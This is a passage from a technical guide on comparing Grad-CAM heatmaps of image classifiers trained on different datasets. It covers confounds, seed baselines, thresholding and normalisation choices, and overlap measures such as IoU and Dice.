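A researcher can't compare heatmaps from different photographs by measuring overlap cell by cell. The cell in row 3, column 4 may contain a wheel in one photograph and sky in another, so the overlap mostly measures whether the two objects are in the same place. The researcher can only compare summaries that mean the same thing for any picture, such as the fraction of the image that the heatmap highlights or the share of the heatmap that falls on the object.

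Training one model per dataset and showing all of them the same images removes this problem, and it most directly tests whether training on different data changes what classifiers attend to. But two collections usually differ in all the ways that Torralba and Efros listed, from the choice of scenes to the negative set, so this design can attribute a difference between the heatmaps only to the dataset as a whole, not to a particular property. Test images from one collection also favour the model trained on it, so a fairer test uses held-out images from both collections and, if possible, from a third.

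Training classifiers on altered versions of one dataset can isolate the effect of a single property. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (Deviyani, 2022) uses an imbalanced sample of UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, age and ethnicity. Deviyani balanced the sample in several ways, including discarding images from the larger groups, transforming existing images geometrically and generating new faces. She then trained a classifier on each version and tested it on UTKFace and other face collections. The gender classifier trained with generated faces was 91.7% accurate on UTKFace, 91.0% on LFWA+ and 83.3% on CelebA. These results compare accuracy, but Grad-CAM could be run on the same classifiers to see whether balancing the data also moved the heatmaps.

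Most alterations change more than the researcher intends. Discarding images shrinks the training set, and generated faces may contain artefacts that a classifier can learn. When images are discarded, a useful control is a model trained on the original dataset with the same number of images removed at random.

Heatmaps from a classifier trained to predict which dataset an image came from show what distinguishes the datasets, such as a watermark or a typical background. A car classifier trained on one of these datasets may ignore the watermark, because it wasn't trained to tell the datasets apart. This design is therefore useful for finding candidate differences, but the researcher then has to test them on the models being studied.

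### Confounds in the images and classes

Object size directly affects any measure of how much of a heatmap falls on the object. A uniform heatmap puts 60% of its total on an object that fills 60% of the picture and 10% on one that fills 10%. If one dataset has close-ups and the other has street scenes, the same model will seem to attend to objects more in the close-ups. Centring has a similar effect, since a heatmap that is always brightest in the middle scores well on a dataset of centred objects. Matching the test images by object size and position removes much of the problem, although it leaves fewer images.

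The class list affects a model's heatmaps because a network learns to distinguish each class from the others on the list. A network that only has to separate cars from aeroplanes can rely on road and sky, while one that has to separate cars from lorries needs the shape of the vehicle. These two networks could train on identical photographs of cars and still produce different heatmaps for "car". Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping only the classes that both datasets contain, merging categories where one dataset is more detailed, and training both models on the same list with the same number of images per class.

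Differences in image resolution can also affect what a network learns. If most of a dataset's original images are small, enlarging them for training leaves them without fine detail, and a network trained on them may rely more on larger shapes. This effect comes from the data but is unrelated to which scenes or objects the dataset contains. Shrinking all training images to the lowest common resolution before enlarging them, as Saleknia and Sabokrou did in one experiment, reduces the difference in resolution but lowers accuracy somewhat.

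A common preprocessing procedure resizes an image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which discards about 23% of the area, all of it at the edges. If only one of the two models receives the cropped version, the heatmaps don't line up, and that model's heatmap can't highlight anything in the discarded edges. Both models therefore need the same cropping at test time. Each model also needs the colour normalisation used in its own training, even if the two differ.

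### Accuracy and misclassified images

Heatmaps also change as a network gets better at its task. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained three architectures from scratch on each of three 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They saved ten versions of each network during training, which gave 90 models with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. As accuracy rose, VGG-16's heatmaps became much more concentrated in a few places. ResNet-50's did too, but less so, and those of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network, showed no clear trend.

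A model trained on a larger or cleaner dataset could therefore have tighter heatmaps because it is more accurate. In this experiment, accuracy and training time rose together, so either could be the cause. The heatmaps of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also became more sensitive to small changes in the image as accuracy increased. But the paper's abstract associates further training of ResNet-50 with lower sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

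One way to control for accuracy is to use an earlier version of the more accurate model, from the point where its accuracy matched the other's. However, that version's heatmaps may still be unstable. Göller and colleagues cite a finding by Terzieva and others that heatmaps are unstable early in training and settle later than accuracy does. A safer approach is to repeat the comparison at several points in training and check whether the difference between datasets persists.

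Misclassified images raise a related problem, since two models that disagree about an image may have different heatmaps for that reason alone. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, which compares six pretrained networks, uses only images that all six classified correctly and requires a minimum margin in their combined prediction. This works well when every model is accurate, but it can discard much of the data in a comparison across datasets. If one model is right on 90% of the test images and the other on 60%, both are right on between 50% and 60% of them, and those images are likely to be the easy ones.

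The images fall into four groups: those both models classify correctly, those only the first does, those only the second does, and those neither does. Reporting heatmap similarity for each group is more informative than keeping only one group. Computing every heatmap for the true class keeps the groups comparable.

### Why the architecture has to stay the same

Heatmaps from different architectures are not directly comparable, even when the models' predictions agree perfectly. In *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi fine-tuned five networks on the same ten ImageNet classes and collected 307 new photographs. For the 300 that all five networks classified correctly, they measured how well the heatmaps matched the outlines of the objects, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines many thresholds. With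 equal penalties for missing part of the object and for highlighting the background, MobileNet scored 0.46, InceptionV3 0.45, ResNet-50 0.35, VGG-16 0.32 and a vision transformer 0.30. Because these networks shared training classes and test images, a similar gap between a MobileNet trained on one dataset and a VGG-16 trained on another would be little evidence that the datasets caused it.

Some architectures produce heatmaps that barely depend on the image. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a ResNet-18 with an added attention module gave nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every semiconductor wafer image, across all nine classes. A DenseNet-121 trained on the same data gave visibly different heatmaps, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps for a small vision transformer were blank.

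An older experiment shows how much Grad-CAM can depend on a network's internal arithmetic. *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (Widdicombe and Julier, 2021) compared five ordinary networks with five binarised ones, all pretrained on ImageNet. A binarised network restricts its weights and activations to two values, usually +1 and −1, to save memory and power. It uses the sign function, which has no useful gradient, so the backward pass relies on a substitute.

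Most of the ordinary networks had clear heatmaps over the object. EfficientNet-B0 was the exception. Its heatmap for a photograph of a robin looked reversed, with the highlight around the bird instead of on it. Of the binarised networks, only QuickNet consistently highlighted the object. Several of the others mostly highlighted background, and one heatmap was blank. When Widdicombe and Julier left out Grad-CAM's ReLU and inverted the result, some binarised networks had heatmaps closer to those of the ordinary networks.

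They did not establish the cause, but the Grad-CAM formula suggests one. After a ReLU layer, activations are never negative, so a channel with a negative weight can only lower the value of a cell. But where an activation is −1, a channel with a weight of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the cell. If those cells are in the background, the heatmap highlights the background. EfficientNet's activation function also allows slightly negative values, so something similar may have happened with the robin.

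Widdicombe and Julier judged the heatmaps by eye and called their experiments inconclusive, but someone who had trained an ordinary network on one dataset and a binarised one on another could easily have concluded that the second dataset made its network attend to the background. The same caution applies to comparing networks of different sizes within one family. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably have better-localised explanations, so there is no simple correction for a difference in size.

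### The seed baseline

Two networks with the same architecture and training data still differ if their random seeds differ. The seed sets the starting values of the weights and usually the order of the training images. The seed baseline is the average similarity between the heatmaps of such networks on the same test images. If two networks were trained on different datasets, only a heatmap similarity below this baseline is evidence that the datasets had different effects.

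In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with 10,675 images and one for pneumonia with 14,863. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021 with "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title changed to "Trustworthiness". On each set, they trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet-121, all starting from ImageNet weights. They then applied eight heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, and tested whether the heatmaps located the disease, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and matched between the two InceptionV3 networks and between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121.

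They measured the similarity between heatmaps with SSIM, an index that combines brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. For pneumothorax, SSIM ranged across methods from 0.176 to 0.643 between the two InceptionV3 networks and from 0.169 to 0.487 between the two architectures. For pneumonia, the ranges were 0.270 to 0.836 and 0.184 to 0.754, respectively. Grad-CAM was below 0.5 in both pneumothorax comparisons and above 0.5 in both pneumonia comparisons. For pneumonia, every method produced more similar heatmaps after retraining than after a change of architecture. For pneumothorax, some methods did, but Grad-CAM did not.

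Arun and colleagues treated an SSIM of 0.5 as a pass because it is the midpoint of the scale. This is too low for Grad-CAM. To set a threshold for another test, they compared the same network's heatmaps of different, randomly chosen X-rays, and found an average SSIM of 0.435 for pneumothorax and 0.542 for pneumonia. Two Grad-CAM heatmaps of different patients would therefore usually pass the pneumonia test. Chest X-rays all have a similar layout, which probably explains much of the similarity between the heatmaps.

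Arun and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the outputs of networks trained directly to locate the disease. After retraining, these outputs had a similarity of 0.976 for pneumothorax, far above every heatmap method, and 0.802 for pneumonia, where XRAI scored higher, at 0.836. That standard is too strict for heatmaps, because the localisation networks learned from annotated locations, while a classifier only had to get the label right, which two classifiers can do using different evidence. All eight heatmap methods failed at least one test, and they recommended using networks trained for localisation when the aim is to find an abnormality. For comparing models, the main weakness is that each repeatability result comes from a single pair of networks.

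Recent measurements use more networks and vary widely. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions of each of six networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. For each network, they compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps of all 45 pairs of versions by their correlation and by the IoU of their brightest regions.

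| Network | Mean correlation | IoU of the top 5% of pixels | IoU of the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| VGG-19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Barlow Twins (a self-supervised ResNet) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

These values are close to a best case because Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained convolutional layers frozen and trained only a small network on top. All ten versions therefore had the same feature maps and could differ only in how they weighted them. Training the whole network would normally let the heatmaps vary more. Even so, the DenseNet-161 versions shared less than half of their brightest regions, although their predictions correlated at 0.90, so similar predictions don't guarantee similar heatmaps. Heatmaps from different architectures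 generally agreed weakly, and much less than those from versions of the same architecture.

*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found that Grad-CAM's agreement across random initialisations varied more than that of any other method it tested, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in the correlation. That figure doesn't carry over directly to photographs. But results vary so much between these studies that a researcher can't take a seed baseline from the literature and has to measure it on networks with the same architecture, starting weights and training procedure as the ones in the comparison.

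Averaging over many images may give more stable results than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their contribution across a dataset and correlates the rankings of differently trained models. Most of these correlations remained highly stable when the models were retrained with several seeds, even though individual heatmaps can vary.

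### How many models to train

With one model per dataset, adding more test images does little to separate an effect of the dataset from an effect of the seed. Suppose the quantity of interest is the share of the heatmap on the object. Let $\sigma_s$ be its standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_e$ the remaining standard deviation between images. With $n$ models and $m$ images, the standard error of a dataset's average is roughly

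$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}.$$

If $\sigma_s = 0.05$ and $\sigma_e = 0.20$, one model and 1,000 images give a standard error of 0.050. Counting only the variation between images gives 0.006, about eight times too small, and two networks trained on identical data would then appear to differ significantly. Doubling the number of images leaves the correct standard error at 0.050, while training five models reduces it to 0.023. The trained model is therefore the unit of replication, and the number of models is the sample size for any claim about training data.

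A permutation test accounts for this. The researcher calculates how much more similar the heatmaps are within datasets than between them, then repeats the calculation for every way of dividing the models into two equal groups. Six models, three per dataset, can be divided in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four per dataset, there are 35 divisions and the minimum is 0.029. With five, there are 126 and the minimum is 0.008. Researchers commonly use three seeds per dataset, which is too few for this test to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

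The example heatmaps in a paper should also be chosen carefully, because a few striking pictures can influence readers more than the statistics do. *Unbiased identification of cell identity in dense mixed neural cultures*, a study of microscope images, sets a good example by choosing its Grad-CAM images at random and reporting the random seed. It also counts independent training runs as its sample size.

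### A centred blob and an untrained network

Two models' heatmaps can agree because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. A simple control is a fixed heatmap that is brightest at the centre and fades towards the edges, with about the same highlighted area as the real heatmaps. The researcher compares it with each model's heatmaps using the same measure. If the models' heatmaps resemble the control as much as they resemble each other, their agreement may only reflect that both highlight the centre.

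Such a control can be hard to beat. Arun and colleagues averaged all the annotated outlines in their training and validation images into a single mask and used it as the prediction for every test image. Grad-CAM was no better than this mask at locating pneumothorax, and worse at locating pneumonia.

Comparing heatmaps with a centred blob would miss the wafer network's fixed highlight, which was always in a corner. Comparing one model's heatmap of an image with another model's heatmap of a different image detects fixed patterns anywhere in the frame. The cattle study uses a version of this comparison, with both images from the same class, as its lower reference point for agreement. For the upper reference point, it splits a set of 25 separately trained final layers into two halves and measures how well their heatmaps agree.

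An untrained network, with the same architecture as the trained models but random weights, shows how much of a heatmap comes from the architecture and the image alone. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, a test on 40 apple leaf images compared Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after randomisation. The rank correlation was 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomised and 0.18 when the whole network was. In the study by Arun and colleagues, full randomisation gave an SSIM of 0.430 for pneumothorax and 0.369 for pneumonia. The pneumothorax value was almost the same as the 0.435 for different X-rays. Neither measure reached zero, so a small positive similarity between two trained models' heatmaps may have nothing to do with their training.

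If both models started from ImageNet weights, a second version of this control keeps those weights and randomises only the new final layer. It shows how much agreement could come from the models' shared starting weights.

These controls also give a scale for the main result. Let $s_{AB}$ be the average similarity between models trained on datasets A and B, $s_{\text{seed}}$ the seed baseline, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ the similarity between retrained models on different images. Then

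$$r = \frac{s_{AB} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{seed}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

is 1 if changing the dataset matters no more than changing the seed, and 0 if the models agree no more on the same image than on unrelated ones. With values of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40, $r$ is 0.5. If the seed baseline is barely above $s_{\text{diff}}$, as it would be for a network that highlights the same corner of every image, the denominator is close to zero and the heatmaps are no use for comparing datasets.

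## Turning a heatmap into a mask

Calculating the ratio $r$ requires a measure of similarity. IoU, one of the most common, compares masks instead of heatmaps. A mask only marks each cell as in or out. To make one, a program normalises the heatmap and keeps the cells that reach a threshold. The choice of threshold can affect whether two models appear to agree.

### Normalising by the maximum

Raw Grad-CAM values have no fixed scale, so programs usually divide each heatmap by its own largest value:

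$$\hat{L}_c(p) = \frac{L_c(p)}{\max_q L_c(q)}.$$

The brightest cell becomes 1, and every other cell becomes a fraction of it. This scaling discards the strength of the evidence. Raw values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do raw values of 20, 10 and 0. Two models can therefore have identical masks for an image even if the evidence for "car" is strong in one model and almost absent in the other.

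Recording the raw maximum next to each mask keeps this information. Raw values are hard to compare between two networks because one network's class scores may be larger overall. A safer measure is the image's raw maximum divided by the same model's median raw maximum over all test images, which shows whether the evidence is weak for that model.

Many programs use min-max normalisation, which also subtracts the smallest value:

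$$\frac{L_c(p) - \min_q L_c(q)}{\max_q L_c(q) - \min_q L_c(q)}.$$

Dividing by the maximum and min-max normalisation give the same result when a heatmap contains a zero, as most do after Grad-CAM's ReLU. They differ when every cell is positive. If the values run from 0.6 to 1, dividing by the maximum leaves them unchanged, and a threshold of 0.5 selects the whole image. Min-max normalisation stretches the same values to run from 0 to 1, which makes a nearly uniform heatmap look sharply focused.

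The difference is larger for CAM heatmaps, which keep their negative values. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single very low cell can distort a min-max heatmap. A neutral cell with a raw value of 0 becomes 0.2 if the heatmap's values run from −0.1 to 0.4, but 0.5 if they run from −0.4 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore leaves neutral background out of the first mask but includes it in the second. Applying the ReLU before normalising avoids this, so the order needs checking in any program that offers both steps.

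### Heatmaps that are zero everywhere

An all-zero heatmap can produce a full or an empty mask, depending on the code. A program that keeps cells greater than or equal to 15% of the raw maximum will keep all of them, because the cells and the threshold are all zero. With a strict "greater than", the mask is empty. Some programs add a tiny constant to the denominator when normalising the heatmap to avoid dividing by zero, which also gives an empty mask.

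Two empty masks have an IoU of 0/0. Counting it as 1 or 0 would treat missing evidence as perfect agreement or complete disagreement, so it is better to leave these images out of the average and report how many there were. If only one mask is empty, the IoU is correctly 0, but it doesn't measure a difference in location, so these images also belong in a separate count for each model. A large number of empty heatmaps may be caused by a programming error, such as reading a vision transformer's patch tokens after the last layer.

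### Thresholds in use

Most thresholds come from weakly supervised object localisation, the task of locating objects with a network trained only on image-level labels. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh et al., 2020) lists the rules behind six methods. CAM keeps every cell that reaches 20% of the maximum. CutMix, which trains networks on images patched together from several photographs, uses 15%. *MinMaxCAM* (2021), however, includes the CutMix paper among those with a threshold of 20%.

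These numbers have little theory behind them. *Semantic-Aware Graph Matching Mechanism for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2023) also uses 20% and describes it as "empirically set". *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 35%. In *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a study of radar images, 45% gave a good box around the target. At 30% the box included too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the target. The best of three thresholds also differed between images.

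Selvaraju and colleagues chose a 15% threshold for Grad-CAM's localisation test on ImageNet. They computed a heatmap for each class the network predicted, binarised it at that threshold and drew a box around the largest connected region. This test produced the errors given earlier, 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM. Both errors cover only the most probable class (top-1) and include images where either the class or the box was wrong.

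Grad-CAM's small lead comes from more accurate classification rather than better heatmaps. Among correctly classified images, the box was also correct about 62% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM. The two methods also used different thresholds, so the result does not show whether Grad-CAM covers objects better or worse than CAM.

Other studies binarise heatmaps to analyse models. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) thresholds Grad-CAM heatmaps at half their maximum before comparing them with object masks. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues, 2025) uses the median as the threshold when comparing models on X-rays.

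Some researchers instead keep a fixed share of the image's pixels. *Gradient Mask* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) selects the 15% with the highest values, which is easy to confuse with Selvaraju and colleagues' threshold of 15% *of the maximum value*. In a related earlier method, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses pixels above the 95% quantile as examples of the object's colours and pixels below the 30% quantile as examples of the background's. A separate segmentation program then finds the object's outline, because the highest values may cover only its most distinctive part.

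### The same two heatmaps under five rules

A threshold relative to the maximum lets the area of the mask vary. A fixed share makes all masks equally large. Take two heatmaps of ten cells each, already normalised:

- A: 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0
- B: 1, 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0

Before normalisation, B had the same values as A except for its first cell, which was 2 instead of 1. Dividing by 2 halved all the others.

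| Rule | Cells kept in A | Cells kept in B | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| At least 20% of the maximum | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| At least 15% of the maximum | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Above the median | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Top three cells | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The cells have the same brightness order in both heatmaps, so the last two rules give perfect agreement. But B is more concentrated, with 51% of its total in the brightest cell, compared with 34% for A. Because of this difference, the masks made with thresholds relative to the maximum overlap poorly, and a reader who sees only an IoU of 0.33 may conclude that the models attend to different places.

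A fixed share has the opposite weakness, because the mask is the same size however concentrated the heatmap is. A heatmap with the values 1, 0.02 and 0.01 followed by seven zeros has the same top three cells as A, even though nearly all of its evidence is in one cell. If training on a second dataset made a classifier rely on a small detail instead of the whole object, the mask could stay the same. Reporting both the average mask area under a relative threshold and the overlap under a fixed share shows spread and position separately.

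Cells exactly at the threshold also matter on such coarse grids. Cell 3 of A is exactly 0.5, so changing the rule from "at least" to "more than" half the maximum shrinks A's mask to two cells and raises the IoU from 0.33 to 0.5. A paper therefore has to state both the threshold and whether the mask includes cells equal to it.

### Why the median may not select half the image

A median threshold works like a fixed share of 50%, as in the example above, unless more than half of the cells are zero, which is common after the ReLU. A 7 × 7 heatmap with 15 positive cells and 34 zeros, for instance, has a median of 0. Halimi Milani and colleagues include only cells strictly greater than the median, so their mask would contain the 15 positive cells, or 31% of the image. If the mask also included cells equal to the median, it would contain all 49.

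In this situation the rule no longer distinguishes strong evidence from weak, because the mask treats a cell at 0.001 the same as the peak. Mask areas also vary between models, which removes the usual reason for choosing the median. If heatmaps from one dataset have many zeros and those from the other have few, the rule effectively applies a different threshold to each model.

Other fixed shares can fail in the same way. If a program has to keep the top 12 cells of a heatmap with only eight positive ones, it must fill the other four places with cells tied at zero. Sorting routines often break ties by position, so two models' masks could share four cells in the same corner that neither model highlights. A simple safeguard is to exclude zeros from every mask and report how often a mask falls short of its intended size.

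### How thresholds affected a ranking of methods

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported that new methods localised objects better than CAM. The best published top-1 accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe, Oh and colleagues called this improvement illusory in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) and named thresholds as one cause.

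Several of the newer methods hide parts of the image or erase parts of the feature maps during training, so the network has to find evidence in more of the object. On a photograph of a duck, CAM's heatmap peaked on the face, while the heatmaps from two of these methods, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, spread over the body. At a fixed threshold, a more even heatmap gives a larger box, which can look like better localisation. When Choe and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, box quality differed much less between methods.

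They then retested CAM and five later methods on three architectures and three datasets. They tuned each method on the same number of annotated images, trying 30 random combinations of settings. The best of the five, Hide-and-Seek, beat CAM's average of 63.8 by only 0.2 points. In the extended version of the study, which used revised measures, CAM averaged 64.5 and the other five scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. Replacing min-max normalisation with division by the maximum moved CutMix from 0.5 points below CAM to 0.2 above it.

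Choe and colleagues also equalised the tuning data and the length of training in their retest, and they stopped counting classification errors as localisation errors, so the retest did not isolate the effect of thresholds. Their results show that the published ranking was unreliable, but not how much of the apparent progress each of these factors explains.

Kim and colleagues later found that the retest's results depended on normalisation. On the bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek scored 60.58 and CAM 61.13 with min-max normalisation. Dividing by the maximum instead put Hide-and-Seek ahead, 65.37 to 62.37. Both comparisons used the best threshold for each method. This doesn't remove the problem, because each method still used one threshold for all the images, and min-max normalisation shifts each heatmap by a different amount. On OpenImages, which has a wider range of objects, CAM stayed ahead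 with either normalisation.

The result that CAM was best on average still appears in the literature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents it as a warning about evaluation, with averages of 61.2 for CAM and 60.9 for CutMix. Researchers have been less consistent in adopting the new measures. *MinMaxCAM* used them within a year or so, but both 2025 localisation papers described above still draw boxes at a single fixed threshold, although *Region-CAM* also reports averages over the full range of thresholds.

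Two classifiers trained on different datasets can differ in the same way as CAM and Hide-and-Seek. Choe and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely across datasets and architectures, and that heatmaps were more sharply peaked for OpenImages than for ImageNet. If one training set produces flatter heatmaps, a fixed threshold will give that model larger masks, and the IoU between the two models' masks will fall even where the models rank every region identically.

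### Threshold sweeps

A threshold sweep repeats the comparison at many thresholds, for instance from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For heatmaps A and B, the IoUs at those nine thresholds are 0.83, 0.60, 0.50, 0.67, 0.33, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00, which average 0.60. A paper that used only one threshold could have reported almost any of these values. Averaging over many images gives a smoother curve of IoU against threshold.

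When annotated objects are available, a sweep can produce one score that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. At each threshold $\tau$, precision is the share of the mask that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that lies in the mask. Choe and colleagues lower the threshold step by step and compute the pixel average precision,

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big),$$

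which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For datasets that only have boxes, they use the highest accuracy at any threshold. The later version of that measure averages the results for three standards of a correct box, with IoUs of at least 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Choosing the threshold with the highest IoU doesn't work for comparing two heatmaps, because at a threshold of zero both masks cover the whole image and the IoU is 1 for any pair of models. The researcher should plot IoU against threshold over the full range, along with each model's average mask area, and draw the same curve for the seed baseline. A difference between datasets is convincing if the IoU between datasets stays below the seed baseline over most of the range. If the curves cross, the conclusion depends on the threshold. The points on a curve all come from the same heatmaps, so results at different thresholds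 are not independent evidence.

### Fixing the threshold on separate images

Some studies need a single mask per image, for example to cover the highlighted region and see how the prediction changes. The threshold should then be chosen using images that are not part of the final comparison. Choe and colleagues split each dataset into training images with only class labels, a small tuning set with annotated objects, and a test set for the final result. The tuning set contains 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for the bird dataset and 25 for OpenImages. They consider it a violation of the protocol to repeatedly check different settings on the test set.

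The criterion for choosing the threshold matters as much as choosing it on separate images. Picking the value that shows the largest difference between two models would exaggerate that difference, even on separate images. Picking the value at which the masks best match the objects assumes that a good classifier uses only the object. Choe and colleagues use ducks on a lake to explain why this can fail. If water is better evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are, an accurate heatmap gives the water a higher value than the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold can recover the outline of the duck.

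Matching the models by area avoids this assumption. The researcher uses the separate images to find, for each model, the threshold at which its masks cover an average of, say, 20% of the image, and then keeps both thresholds fixed for the test images. The masks can still vary in size from one image to another, but neither model has larger masks overall merely because its heatmaps are flatter. Because this removes the average difference in spread from the comparison, the paper should report both thresholds. A difference between them, such as 0.2 for one model and 0.5 for the other, is also a result.

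Localisation tests often keep only the largest connected region because they need one box per object. A comparison of what classifiers attend to should normally keep every region. If a car classifier highlights both a wheel and a patch of road, discarding the smaller region leaves out part of what the classifier attends to.

### When to skip the mask

Masks are necessary for covering up a region of an image and convenient for measuring how much of the image a model highlights. Comparing two heatmaps on the same grid doesn't require masks, because a correlation can use all 49 values. Measuring the share of a heatmap that falls on an annotated object doesn't require binarising the heatmap either, since that share is the sum of the values inside the object divided by the total.

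Binarising can also make small differences look large. A cell just above the cut-off in one heatmap and just below it in another counts as a full disagreement. When only a few cells per image are highlighted, one such cell can change the IoU considerably. For instance, the heatmaps of Re Depaolini and Hasson's VGG-16 versions correlated almost perfectly, but their brightest pixels overlapped less well.

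## Measuring how similar two maps are

Two heatmaps can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another, because the measures depend on different properties of the maps. In the formulas below, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of two heatmaps in cell $i$, and $A$ and $B$ are the corresponding masks.

### IoU and Dice

Dice is a close relative of IoU. It divides the area that two masks share by their average area instead of their combined area:

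$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

IoU and Dice both run from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. Dice always increases with IoU, so the two rank pairs of masks in the same order, and reporting both adds little. Between 0 and 1, Dice is the higher number. For example, an IoU of 0.33 corresponds to a Dice of 0.50, so a reader who compares one paper's Dice with another's IoU will see a difference even when the overlap is the same.

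A paper's formula is also worth checking. The appendix by Moayeri and colleagues gives IoU with the sum of the two areas as the denominator, without subtracting the shared part, so two identical masks would score 0.5. This may only be a misprint.

Both measures mislead when masks are small. A 4 × 4 mask shifted sideways by one cell has an IoU of 0.60 with the original, but a 2 × 2 mask shifted the same way has an IoU of 0.33. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluation measures for image analysis, lists this as a drawback of IoU for tasks where sizes vary a lot. A model with more concentrated heatmaps can therefore seem less consistent than another, even if the highlights of both move the same distance.

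### Chance overlap

Unrelated masks also overlap. Suppose one mask covers a share $p$ of the image, the other covers a share $q$, and their positions are independent. A given cell is in both masks with probability $pq$ and in at least one with probability $p + q - pq$, so the IoU to expect is about

$$J_0 = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

The IoU expected by chance is 0.33 for two masks that each cover half the image, 0.11 for two 20% masks and 0.026 for two 5% masks. An IoU of 0.33 is therefore no evidence of agreement between half-image masks, but it is about 13 times the chance level for 5% masks.

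The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. On a 7 × 7 grid with two cells in each mask, it gives 0.021, while the exact average is 0.027. In this case, 92% of random pairs don't overlap. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), which uses random masks inside a network, derives the same approximation for masks of equal size and finds a close match with the masks it generates.

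Few papers on heatmaps report a chance level, but Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) do in *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*. They cut microscope slides of rat liver into overlapping tiles and checked whether the heatmaps of neighbouring tiles agreed where the tiles overlapped. With masks of the top 10% of pixels, the IoU was typically 0.4 to 0.5, well above the chance level of 0.05.

The X-ray comparison by Halimi Milani and colleagues shows the opposite. With median masks, the average IoU with a reference heatmap was 0.46 for models trained on the same kind of X-ray and 0.32 for models trained on a different kind. If the masks covered half the image, 0.32 is what chance would give and 0.46 is only modestly better. The chance level would be lower if zeros in the heatmaps made the masks smaller, so the paper would need to report mask areas to settle this.

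A simple correction puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

$$\frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}.$$

For Re Depaolini and Hasson's DenseNet-161 versions, IoU rose from 0.41 for the top 5% of pixels to 0.58 for the top 25%. After correcting for chance overlap, the values are 0.39 and 0.51, so larger masks explain only part of the increase. The correction works best for masks of equal size, because a 5% mask that lies entirely inside a 20% mask has an IoU of only 0.25.

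When both models' heatmaps tend to fall near the centre of the image, they overlap more by chance than the formula predicts. Suppose two models' 20% masks always fall in the central half of the picture but are otherwise unrelated. Each covers 40% of that half, so the expected IoU is 0.25 instead of 0.11. Comparing heatmaps of different images, as in the controls described earlier, accounts for this effect, so it gives a better estimate of chance overlap for real photographs.

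### Heatmaps and object masks

When the object's outline is known, the simplest measure is the pointing game. A heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest cell lies on the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The score depends only on the brightest cell, so a heatmap with 1 on a car and 0.99 on the road counts the same as one with 1 on the car and 0 on the road. Larger objects also get more hits by chance.

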